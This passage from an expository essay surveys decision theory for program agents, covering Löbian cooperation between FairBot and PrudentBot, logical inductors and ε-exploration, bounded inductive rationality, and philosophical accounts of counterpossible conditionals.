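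The troll is contrived, and Demski allows that the problem may be too hard and that we may have to accept agents with this weakness. But he also sees a catch-22 in the chicken rule. Agents without it are open to spurious proofs in problems as simple as choosing between two bills, but adding it gives them a new "dumb reason" to act, which a Löbian proof can use to make the act look bad.

### Cooperation between different programs

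Löb's theorem can also lead programs that are not copies of each other to cooperate. McAfee's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with an opponent whose text is identical to its own. A less strict program could run its opponent's program and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead studies a program called FairBot, which reads the opponent's code and cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

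Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The result is not obvious, because mutual defection seems consistent too. The proof does not require the two programs to be copies, so suppose different people wrote FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 in different languages. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

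1. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves that FairBot 1 does, so PA proves □A → B. Likewise, it proves □B → A.
2. Together these give: if A and B are each provable, then A and B are both true.
3. If the combined sentence "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
4. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds its proof, and both cooperate.

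They cooperate because each program cooperates only if it proves that the other will. By the same argument, two programs that each defect only if they prove that the other will defect would both defect. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even when their axioms contradict each other, as long as both can prove every theorem of some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

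FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and collect 3. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if two conditions hold. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent must prove that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second condition needs the extra axiom for opponents like FairBot. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because PA does not prove that the program cooperates, and proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent.

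The table gives each program's payoff in the usual version of the game.

| Program | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against FairBot | Against a differently written version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee's program | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend PrudentBot's exploitation of a program that always cooperates, which some readers may find unkind. In the example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus has technically cooperated, because it could have mutated to make its host much sicker and did not, but nobody thinks the patient should spread it in return.

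FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. How a modal agent acts depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. A computer can work out what any two modal agents will do to each other from the formulas that define them, without searching for proofs. Modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that they always act alike, however different their code is. McAfee's program can treat such opponents differently, so it is not a modal agent.

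No modal agent is best against every opponent. If two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, some third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues also found that agents that defect against constant defectors fail to reach mutual cooperation with some modal opponents, because those opponents wait too long before cooperating.

Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to length k. If k is too small for any proof to fit, two such programs defect. A bounded form of Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate once k is large enough, although it might seem that each would search to the limit, find nothing and defect. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the required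 size of k as an open problem. Part of the problem is to show that a specific formal system meets a condition the bounded theorem requires.

Such proofs are easy to get wrong by hand, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) sets out the theory of these bounded programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Levine also describes an alternative without proofs, in which a program runs its opponent and responds to the result. With a small probability, the program instead acts without running anything, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than the Löbian one.

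These results show that proofs can connect the acts of programs with different code without using a similarity score. But FairBot does not evaluate what would follow if it gave a different output. It checks only what its opponent will actually do, and its designer has already decided how it will respond. PrudentBot comes closer to evaluating a counterfactual. It cannot consistently assume that it defects against an opponent with which it will in fact cooperate, so it checks how the opponent treats a different program that always defects. This question has a possible antecedent and a definite answer, but the answer may mislead, since an opponent can treat a program that always defects differently from a PrudentBot that happened to defect.

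Barasz and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to people, companies or governments, which cannot reliably exchange source code. They claim only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible. They also note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the problem into a bargaining problem, and proofs do not determine who should get the larger share.

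### The better predictor gets $1

Slepnev devised a game in which this matters. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that uses proof-based UDT and can simulate the human completely.

The human does not know in detail how UDT works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore writes 9, expecting UDT to predict this and write 1. The agent simulates the human and learns that the number is 9. It then tries the outcomes from best to worst, starting with $10. No number it can write leads to $2 or more, because every number above 1 takes the total over 10. PA proves that writing 1 leads to $1, so the agent writes 1 and the human gets $9.

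Soares and Fallenstein found it uncomfortable that an agent could do worse because it predicts better. The human seems to have moved first, although neither player saw the other's number before choosing. In the agent's defense, $1 is more than nothing, and no other number does better against a player who writes 9 whatever happens.

But the human wrote 9 because of a correct belief about how UDT agents respond, and might have written 5 if UDT agents were known to insist on an equal split. The agent's proofs leave out this dependence. Once PA has proved that the human writes 9, it also proves "if A() = 5, the human writes 9", because a proved statement follows from any assumption. *Operationalizing FDT* requires an agent to forget some of what it knows about the effects of its algorithm before it imagines a different output. An agent that reasons from everything it can prove forgets nothing,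 so it holds the human's 9 fixed whatever number it imagines writing.

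## Can probabilities over unproved mathematics do the work?

Spurious proofs arise when PA can prove that the agent will not take some action. But an agent that has not yet worked out its own output can give each possible output a positive probability, as a mathematician might give 70% to an open conjecture, and then condition on each output in turn.

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent may have no idea whether its program returns C or D, but it can be nearly certain that both copies return the same thing. It therefore cooperates, as any follower of EDT would, but it conditions on a mathematical fact. To do this, it needs sensible probabilities for sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Yudkowsky did not supply these in his early work on timeless decision theory, but researchers at MIRI found a general way to define them in 2016.

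### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We may not know the output because the input depended on a coin toss we didn't see, and we can't work out how the coin landed just by thinking. Or the program may check whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we haven't done the calculation. In that case we can find the answer without observing anything new.

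Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 7", because in classical logic a true statement follows from any statement. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950. A reasoner with limited time has to break the law somewhere, and we need a way to tell acceptable violations from foolish ones.

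### A market in mathematical sentences

Under a traditional test of rationality, someone's probabilities are faulty if a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The test is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than she does can always sell her a losing bet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers who can work out their bets reasonably fast.

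In their model, a reasoner sets a price every day for each sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. On day n it might publish everything PA can prove in at most n characters. Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. Each trader has a rule for each day that turns the price history into orders, and a computer must be able to produce the rule for day n in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

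A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. We value its shares under every assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far allow. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. Once the theorem is published, each further share brings a certain profit of 50 cents, so the trader's possible losses never exceed what it spent before then. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. If PA proves "X or Y" but proves neither X nor Y, and shares in X and Y cost 20 and 30 cents, then the trader can pay 50 cents for a pair worth at least $1.

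A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, which means that no trader of the permitted kind exploits them. Such prices do not obviously exist, because traders' orders can depend on the prices themselves. For example, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, the reasoner would lose money at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. They use this to prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their proof combines more and more traders into a single trader and finds prices each day that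 leave it almost nothing to gain.

The prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability, with 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that PA refutes. The more useful results concern sentences whose proofs are still far off. If some fast method generates a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof. If no one with the traders' resources can predict certain very remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10%. A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related. If exactly one of three claims about a program is true for each input, the three prices eventually add up to about 1, even while the inductor cannot determine which claim is true. In a series of games between identical programs, it learns to put a price near zero on "the first returns C and the second returns D" well before it can run either program.

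These results hold only eventually. We could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the criterion is met. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and their shorter conference paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents logical induction as a partial solution.

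### The ten dollars nobody takes

To choose an action, an agent can ask a logical inductor for conditional expectations. Let A be the agent's output, U its payoff, and E_n the expectation that follows from the prices on day n. The rule is to take the action a with the highest value of

E_n(U | A = a).

The probability of a payoff u given A = a is the price of "A = a and U = u" divided by the price of "A = a".

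*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this rule can take a $5 bill over a $10 bill. The paper considers a series of agents, one for each day, each of which uses that day's prices and receives the bill it takes. There is a logical inductor for which the agents never learn to take the $10 and take the $5 every time.

To construct it, he imagines a trader who starts with most of the money in the market. The trader uses this wealth to keep two conditional expectations fixed, a correct one for the $5 and a far too low one for the $10, which we can take to be zero. Each agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. The trader loses no money on the false expectation for the $10, because a conditional bet is called off when its condition fails. The trader can build such a bet from ordinary shares. At a conditional price of 90 cents, the trader buys one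 share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets 0" and sells nine-tenths of a share in "the agent takes the $10", and the sale exactly covers the cost of the purchase.

| What happens | Bought share | Sold shares | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the $10 and gets 0 | +$1 | −$0.90 | +$0.10 |
| Agent takes the $10 and gets something else | 0 | −$0.90 | −$0.90 |
| Agent takes the $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

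Only the case in the last row ever occurs. The trader keeps all its money and does the same thing the next day, and traders with more accurate estimates have too little money to move the price.

The criterion allows this because it constrains prices, and a conditional probability is a ratio of prices. Suppose the price of "the agent takes the $10" has fallen to 0.001. The price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets 10" could then be anything from 0 to 0.001. Both sentences are false, so any price in that range is within 0.001 of the correct value, 0. But the conditional probability of getting 10 given that the agent takes the $10 could be anything from 0 to 1. As with a spurious proof, the agent's low estimate of an action keeps it from taking the action and learning that the estimate is wrong, but this argument does not need Löb's theorem.

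One reader of the post proposed giving money to traders who insist that every action has at least some small probability. This doesn't help, because the rich trader loses money only if agents sometimes really take the $10. Another reader pointed out that the problem goes away if the market must give probability 1 to everything already proved and must respect simple logic. PA can easily prove that taking the $10 leads to 10, so the conditional expectation would be right. But probabilities were meant for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, and it has no experience of actions it never takes. The same discussion includes a fair concession that a rich, hostile trader is a worst case, which people study because the normal behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse. The example proves that a logical inductor can get stuck in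 this way, but not how often one would.

Garrabrant and colleagues had already noticed the gap. In 1993, a mathematician would have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. After the theorem was proved in 1994, any statement followed logically from the assumption that it was false. Garrabrant and colleagues thought a logical inductor might give sensible answers before a proof is found, since its beliefs must still allow for both possibilities, but they could not prove that it does. They did prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom yields a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. However, if the old axioms disprove the new one, the enlarged set is contradictory and the result is of no use.

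### Exploring at random

If the problem is that the agent never takes the $10, we can make it do so occasionally. In ε-exploration (ε is the Greek letter epsilon, used for a small number), the agent takes each action with probability at least ε, using a pseudorandom number that the market cannot predict. This serves the same purpose as playing chicken with the universe does for agents that use proofs. The bets on the $10 are now sometimes settled, so the rich trader loses its money and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

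One obvious drawback is that an agent making many decisions will sometimes do something disastrous on purpose. Garrabrant considers another drawback more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it rates the action highest or because the random number selected it. It learns about actions it normally avoids only from the random cases, but it wants to know what would happen if it took them because it rated them highest. The two cases can differ in how long the computation takes and, above all, in how well others can predict the action. Soares and Fallenstein's agent had a similar problem when it judged its best option by what would happen if cosmic rays caused it to take that option.

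Garrabrant illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is no more powerful than the agent and shares its beliefs. The agent gets the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward for being predicted to take the $5. Suppose, for example, that the reward is $100 multiplied by the probability that day's prices gave to the agent taking the $5. An agent that nearly always takes the $5 gets about $105 a day, and one that nearly always takes the $10 gets about $10.

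An exploring agent will still settle on the $10. The prediction is a number it can look up before acting, and that number is the same whether or not the agent explores that day. If the agent usually takes the $5, it gets about $110 on the rare days when it takes the $10. If it usually takes the $10, it gets about $5 on the rare days when it takes the $5. The $10 looks better by $5 in both cases.

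If the predictor could foresee the random numbers, the result would be reversed. Exploring by taking the $5 would then bring about $105 and exploring by taking the $10 only $10, so the agent would learn to take the $5. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee its exploration. A follower of CDT may find nothing wrong with this. When the predictor can't foresee exploration, a random number changes the act without changing anything upstream of it, as the do-operator does to a physical act, so the experiment answers the causal question correctly. Under FDT, the question is what would happen if the agent's reasoning had a different output, and the experiment can't show that because the random number bypasses the reasoning.

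### Twins that explore separately

Garrabrant adds that an exploring agent will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The same thing happens with twins, for which we can work out the numbers. Suppose two copies of a learning agent play each other every day for the payoffs used before. Both have the same usual act, and each departs from it with probability ε, independently of the other.

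| Usual act of both copies | Average payoff on days the agent cooperates | Average payoff on days the agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2(1 − ε) = 2 − 2ε | 3(1 − ε) + ε = 3 − 2ε |
| Defect | 2ε | 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε |

Defecting brings exactly 1 more than cooperating in both rows. With ε at 1%, two cooperating twins would each find that cooperating brings 1.98 on average and defecting brings 2.98. Each therefore concludes that it should defect, and their daily payoff falls from about 2 each to about 1. The measure of dependence used earlier gives a weight of 0, because the opponent is equally likely to cooperate whether the agent cooperates or defects, even though the two copies' usual acts always match.

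The twins would notice that their payoffs fell when they both switched to defecting, but this does not change the estimate the rule uses, which concerns today's game. By the time the agent chooses, the market has a good estimate of what the other copy usually does at this stage, and given that estimate, the agent's own act provides no further information. Garrabrant describes the imitator in the same way. It increasingly expects defection, and the agent treats that expectation as independent of its own act.

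If the copies instead share one source of random numbers, they always explore together. Cooperating then brings 2 every time and defecting brings 1, so the twins learn to cooperate. Their reasoning is the same in both versions and only the source of random numbers differs, so the experiment must be measuring how their random moves are connected. But each twin needs to know how their deliberate choices are connected. A designer who wants cooperation could give both copies the same random numbers, but then the designer has decided that they should count as connected, and the agents haven't discovered it themselves. The designer also couldn't do this for an opponent that someone else built.

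### A coin made of digits

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns mathematical facts that the agent already knows. It is easiest to see in counterfactual mugging, which normally uses a coin. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent sees heads. Paying now costs $100 and gains nothing. But an agent choosing a policy before the toss would pay, since this is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Updateless decision theory tells the agent to keep using the probabilities it had before it saw the coin, so it pays.

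In the logical version, the thousandth digit of π after the decimal point replaces the coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for $100. If it is even, she pays $10,000 to an agent that she predicts would have paid if it were odd. She makes this prediction before calculating the digit. An agent that has not calculated it gives "odd" a probability of about 50%, so the same expected-value calculation favours paying. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is 9. To remain updateless, it has to keep giving weight to the case where the digit is even, which it can now prove to be contradictory.

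It is hard to say what this would involve. If the agent sets aside only the digit, it still knows programs that compute π, and it knows that any of them will print a 9 in that position. It would have to set aside some of that knowledge too, and it has no rule for how much. The agent could instead return to the beliefs it had before the calculation, but if it goes back far enough to be uncertain about the digit, it may know too little mathematics to understand the predictor or to see that paying is the better policy.

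A coin does not create this difficulty. On the usual Bayesian picture, the agent's prior contains all of mathematics and lacks only the observation, so the agent can return to it without losing any mathematical knowledge. A logical inductor has no such prior. It learns the digit by the same process as everything else it knows about mathematics, and its probabilities on any particular early day may be worthless. Garrabrant reports that universal inductors, an earlier attempt to construct a usable prior, do not work for this purpose.

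Some people will doubt that the agent should pay, because the digit could never have been even, whereas the coin could have landed tails. One reply is that the two bets look identical to an agent that has not done the calculation, and that it would commit to paying in both if it could. Garrabrant stresses this point. An agent that expects to depart later from the plan it now prefers has a reason to rewrite itself, and he regards this as a bad sign for any decision theory, partly because it makes the agent's eventual behaviour hard to predict.

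His own example is meant to show that a stronger predictor does not solve the problem. The agent again takes $5 or $10. A random bit, b, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent knows b when it acts. The predictor is far more powerful than the agent and knows exactly what it would do if told either value of b. Her only disadvantage is that she learns b much later. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward, provided that she predicts it would take the $5 on learning that b is 0. If the reward is $100, the possible policies have these values:

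| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the $5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the $5 if b = 0, the $10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

The agent learns the first policy. When b is 0, there is no reward to win, so the agent does better by taking the $10 than the $5. When b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0, which its present action does not affect. The agent would earn much more on average if it did not know the bit. Because this predictor foresees exploration, taking the $5 would then bring the reward half the time, and the agent would learn to take it.

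Garrabrant finds the same structure in ordinary life, though he admits that the set-up looks contrived. A person with no secret may still refuse to answer a question, and put up with seeming rude, so that her refusal gives nothing away when she does have one. Poker players do much the same when they bluff with some weak hands.

### Judging advice by its promises

Exploration and conditional prices are both attempts to determine what an untaken act would bring. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a theory that assigns no reward to the options an agent doesn't take. Their agent faces a series of decision problems, each with a finite list of options. In each problem, it picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

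They motivate this with a choice between two options. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including its own choice. If it will choose the first option, the second is worth 1, so it should choose the second. If it will choose the second, that option is worth 0, so it should choose the first. So no such agent can always choose the option it knows to be best. In their theory, the payoff of 1 doesn't matter, because an agent that takes the second option always gets 0.

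In each round the agent also states an estimate of the reward it will get. It considers a set of hypotheses, for example every rule that a computer can evaluate within a certain time. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. To count as a "boundedly rational inductive agent", an agent must satisfy two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
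2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, round after round without end, then the agent has tested it by following its advice, and the hypothesis has failed. The total of rewards minus promises over those tests must fall without limit.

These conditions are enough for the agent to learn to take the $10 bill. If a hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises $10, the agent receives that amount whenever it tests the hypothesis, so it never accumulates evidence against it. From some point on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be at least $10. Since its estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, it must get $10 nearly every time. The rich trader cannot interfere, because in this theory the opinion that the $10 is worth nothing is just a low promise, which the agent can ignore. By the same reasoning, the agent learns to take the sure 1/2 in the paradoxical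 problem.

The promises also protect the agent from unrepresentative tests. If it compared two rules by their average rewards, it might test a good rule only in rounds when all the options were poor, and wrongly conclude that the rule was bad. A promise is a claim about a single round, so the agent can check it against that round's reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but small allowances, which become negligible over time, ensure that it eventually gets another chance. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If it had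 just the same amount, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, always recommend a different option with a promised reward of 1, and never be tested.

They prove that if some option reliably pays at least a certain amount, and the agent can identify it quickly, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount. So the agent learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor reliably rewards it. They also prove that the agent learns to value unpredictable options correctly. Given a choice between a fixed sum and a payoff equal to a remote binary digit of π, it learns to take the digit when the sum is below 1/2 and the sum when it is above.

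Two agents of this kind can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each aims only at the reward in the current round. The proof covers almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could each guarantee themselves with a fixed act, which here is 1. For example, suppose both players cooperate in 90% of rounds, chosen at random, and each gives an estimate of 1.5. (We can divide all the payoffs by 3 to keep them between 0 and 1.) They use the remaining rounds for tests. Whenever one player tests a hypothesis, the other defects, which is the worst move for the player running the test. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises more than 1.5 therefore gets only 1 each time. Its record keeps getting worse, so the player is entitled to reject it.

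This reverses the case of the exploring twins, where defecting looked good because the other copy was usually still cooperating when one twin tried it. Here the opponent always defects during the tests, so defecting looks bad. The criterion permits both ways of timing the tests. It even permits two agents that defect together in all but a few rounds, since a little cooperation is enough to lift both averages above 1. Such agents can therefore cooperate, but nothing in the theory leads two particular agents to do so.

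Oesterheld and colleagues could have required random tests, as is common in research on learning. A standard goal in that field is to minimise regret, the gap between the reward of the best option and the reward the agent got. They object that this can make an agent worse off, and give a version of Newcomb's problem to show it. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. The agent's expected reward is then

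1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4,

which rises from 1/4 at p = 0 to 3/4 at p = 1. Its regret is p²/4, which is lowest at p = 0. An agent that minimises regret therefore gives up two-thirds of what it could have had, in order to reduce the value of an option it doesn't take. A committed two-boxer will not be moved by this, as Oesterheld and colleagues recognise, but it does show that rewards for untaken options are not a neutral standard. They conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors that use pseudorandom exploration, but they do not want rationality itself to depend on having random numbers that the environment can't predict.

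Because the theory does without these rewards, it covers only long series of decisions. An agent that faces Newcomb's problem once may do anything and still satisfy the criterion. The agent must also keep testing hypotheses that predict very good results, even when acting on them would be ruinous. It can lose at most 1 in a single round, so these tests become harmless on average, but a real agent might not survive them.

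The theory also doesn't help with facts that the agent already knows. In Garrabrant's game with the hidden bit, a hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of $10 is right in every round where b is 0. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis forever, so it learns to take the $10 in those rounds, and the predictor withholds the $100 whenever b is 1.

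## What do philosophers say about conditionals with impossible antecedents?

Proofs and probabilities both have problems when an agent can tell which output it will not give. Philosophers have studied conditionals with impossible antecedents, called counterpossibles, for decades, usually without decisions in mind. They mainly disagree about whether a counterpossible can ever be false. If none can, it is true that the copy would have defected if the program had returned D, and also true that the copy would have cooperated if the program had returned D. An agent can't use such conditionals to choose between its options. When Soares and Fallenstein adopted the term, they knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that suited decision theory.

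### Truth at the nearest worlds

The standard account of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. To evaluate "if A were so, C would be so", we find the nearest worlds where A is true, meaning those most similar to ours, and check whether C is true there too. Stalnaker assumes a single nearest world, while Lewis allows ties and requires C to hold at all of the nearest worlds. In the nearest worlds where someone heated Goodman's butter to 150°F, physics works as it does here, so the butter melts.

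"Possible" has a broad meaning here. A world without life is possible, but a world in which 2 + 2 = 5 is not. What a given program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, so it is the same in every possible world, and there is no world where the program returns D. That means there is no world where the program returns D and the copy cooperates, so the conditional "if the program had returned D, the copy would have defected" has no exceptions and counts as true. It would also count as true with any other consequent.

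This result follows from modest assumptions, so it is not just an accident of the definition. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Timothy Williamson assumes that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make its antecedent true, and on which of those also make its consequent true. If the antecedent is impossible, there are no such worlds, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. One of them is "if A were so, A would be so", which hardly anyone would call false, so they are all true. People who accept this conclusion are called vacuists, and those who think that some counterpossibles are false are called nonvacuists.

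### Williamson's defence

Most people at first think vacuism must be wrong. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. It seems plainly false that if he had squared it in secret, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, but vacuism counts this conditional as true.

Williamson replies that we have learned to overrule similar reactions elsewhere. "Every unicorn is a fish" sounds false, but logicians count it as true because there is no unicorn that isn't a fish. He also thinks that critics confuse being true with being trivial. Suppose someone is unsure whether Plato and Socrates were the same man, and a trusted friend tells him that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. Since he knows that 2 + 2 could not have been 5, he learns that they were different men. A true counterpossible can also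 mislead. In a discussion of English politics, it would be odd to remark that Hobbes would have become Lord Chancellor if he had squared the circle, because listeners would assume that the two were connected.

His best argument comes from mathematics. To prove that there is no largest prime, suppose that p is the largest. Multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to p and add 1. Dividing the result by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, so if p were the largest prime, the result would be prime. But the result is larger than p, so if p were the largest prime, the result would not be prime. The proof needs both of these counterpossibles to be true. A proof by contradiction works by showing that a subtle impossibility would lead to an absurd one, whereas nonvacuists want to be able to suppose the first without being committed to the second.

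*Williamson on counterpossibles*, a 2018 reply by Berto, French and colleagues, discusses a man who answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7, but mistakenly believes that he answered "13". For a nonvacuist, it is false that he would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13, because he would still have said 11. Williamson argues that this judgment fails on reflection. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps of the same kind, 0 would be 1. Since the man gave 0 right answers, he would then have given 1.

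Williamson still has to explain why vacuism seems so wrong. He thinks that we evaluate a conditional by imagining that its antecedent is true, judging the consequent on that supposition, and giving the whole conditional the same verdict. We picture Hobbes alone in his room with his diagrams, and judge that the children wouldn't have cared. We then reject the claim that they would have, because opposite conditionals with possible antecedents are never both true. We never consider that squaring the circle is impossible. This shortcut is useful, but even nonvacuists can't trust it completely. Anyone following the proof about primes rejects the contradiction within the supposition, but accepts the conditional that has it as a consequent. The shortcut also suggests that our confidence in a conditional should equal the probability of its consequent given its antecedent, so it fails, as EDT does,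 when the antecedent has probability zero.

A nonvacuist could answer that we hold all of mathematics fixed when we read a proof, but not when we talk about Hobbes. Williamson doubts this, because in following the proof we explicitly suppose something that mathematics rules out, and nobody feels a change of context. His point is fair as a description of how people hear the proof, but it doesn't show that no such context exists.

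Williamson may well be right about the English word "if", but that would not help an agent rank its options. His shortcut distinguishes between consequents even when all the conditionals are true, so an agent could perhaps use it without claiming that its results are true. A vacuist could also avoid the problem by having the agent suppose something contingent instead, as Wolfgang Schwarz proposes. Either way, we would still need to know what else to imagine changing along with the program's output.

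### Adding impossible worlds

Nonvacuists usually keep the idea of the nearest worlds and add worlds in which impossible things are true, as Daniel Nolan did in *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997). Hobbes's construction succeeds in some of these worlds, and in the nearest of those the children presumably take no interest in it. Nolan also proposed that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible world. This leaves ordinary counterfactuals unchanged, since we never need an impossible world when the antecedent is true in a possible one. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago developed the approach in their book *Impossible Worlds* (2019), which also applies such worlds to belief, imagination and fiction.

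Including impossible worlds makes nearness much harder to define. In 2013, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed a measure that treats impossible worlds as sets of sentences. One impossible world is nearer than another if it contains fewer sentences that contradict the background facts we hold fixed. If two worlds tie, the nearer one preserves more of the implications that a speaker could recognise by reasoning alone. Williamson objects that counting sentences helps little when both worlds contain infinitely many. He also finds it implausible that nearness should depend on objective features for possible worlds but on a speaker's reasoning for impossible ones, because people handle conditionals with possible and impossible antecedents in much the same way.

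Using a single class of impossible worlds for every impossible supposition creates a further problem. Many philosophers think gold necessarily has atomic number 79, so for them it is impossible that gold had atomic number 50. We still want to reason logically about what would follow if it did. But a theory that allows contradictions may include worlds where logic fails, and if we evaluate the supposition about gold in one of those worlds, we can no longer draw conclusions from it.

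Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, address this by dividing worlds into three layers. The innermost layer contains the possible worlds. Around it are worlds that violate facts such as the atomic number of gold but still obey classical logic. In the outermost layer, logic itself fails, and a world can make "A and B" true while making A false. For each antecedent, a selection function picks the worlds at which to check the consequent, and it must stay as far in as the antecedent allows:

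| Supposition | Where the selected worlds lie | What we can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| I missed the bus | Possible worlds | Logic, and necessary facts such as water being H₂O |
| Water is some other substance, XYZ | Worlds that obey classical logic | Logic |
| Hobbes squared the circle | Worlds where logic can fail | Only the supposition itself |

The basic version of the system allows the selection function to pick no worlds, in which case a counterpossible is true for the reason vacuists give. An extended version requires it to pick at least one. Huang and Wen prove that both systems are complete, meaning that every valid inference has a proof. They also prove that a computer can always determine whether a formula is valid in either system.

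The layers improve on Nolan's condition by protecting logic as well as ordinary counterfactuals. But the logic doesn't determine which worlds the selection function picks within a layer. In Huang and Wen's example, "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children would have been cured" can be false, because the selected worlds need not contain cured children. The logic also allows models in which they do.

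### Counterpossibles in the theory of computation

In one part of mathematics, the ordering of impossible worlds does not have to come from intuition. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether programs stop. Church and Turing also proved that no program can solve the validity problem, which is to tell which sentences of predicate logic are logically valid. No program can determine which sentences of arithmetic are true, either.

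Computer scientists compare such problems by imagining a program with an oracle, like the one in proof-based UDT, that correctly answers every question about one problem, and asking which other problems the program could then solve. With an oracle for the validity problem, a program could decide the halting problem but not arithmetical truth. In ordinary words, if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too, but arithmetical truth would not.

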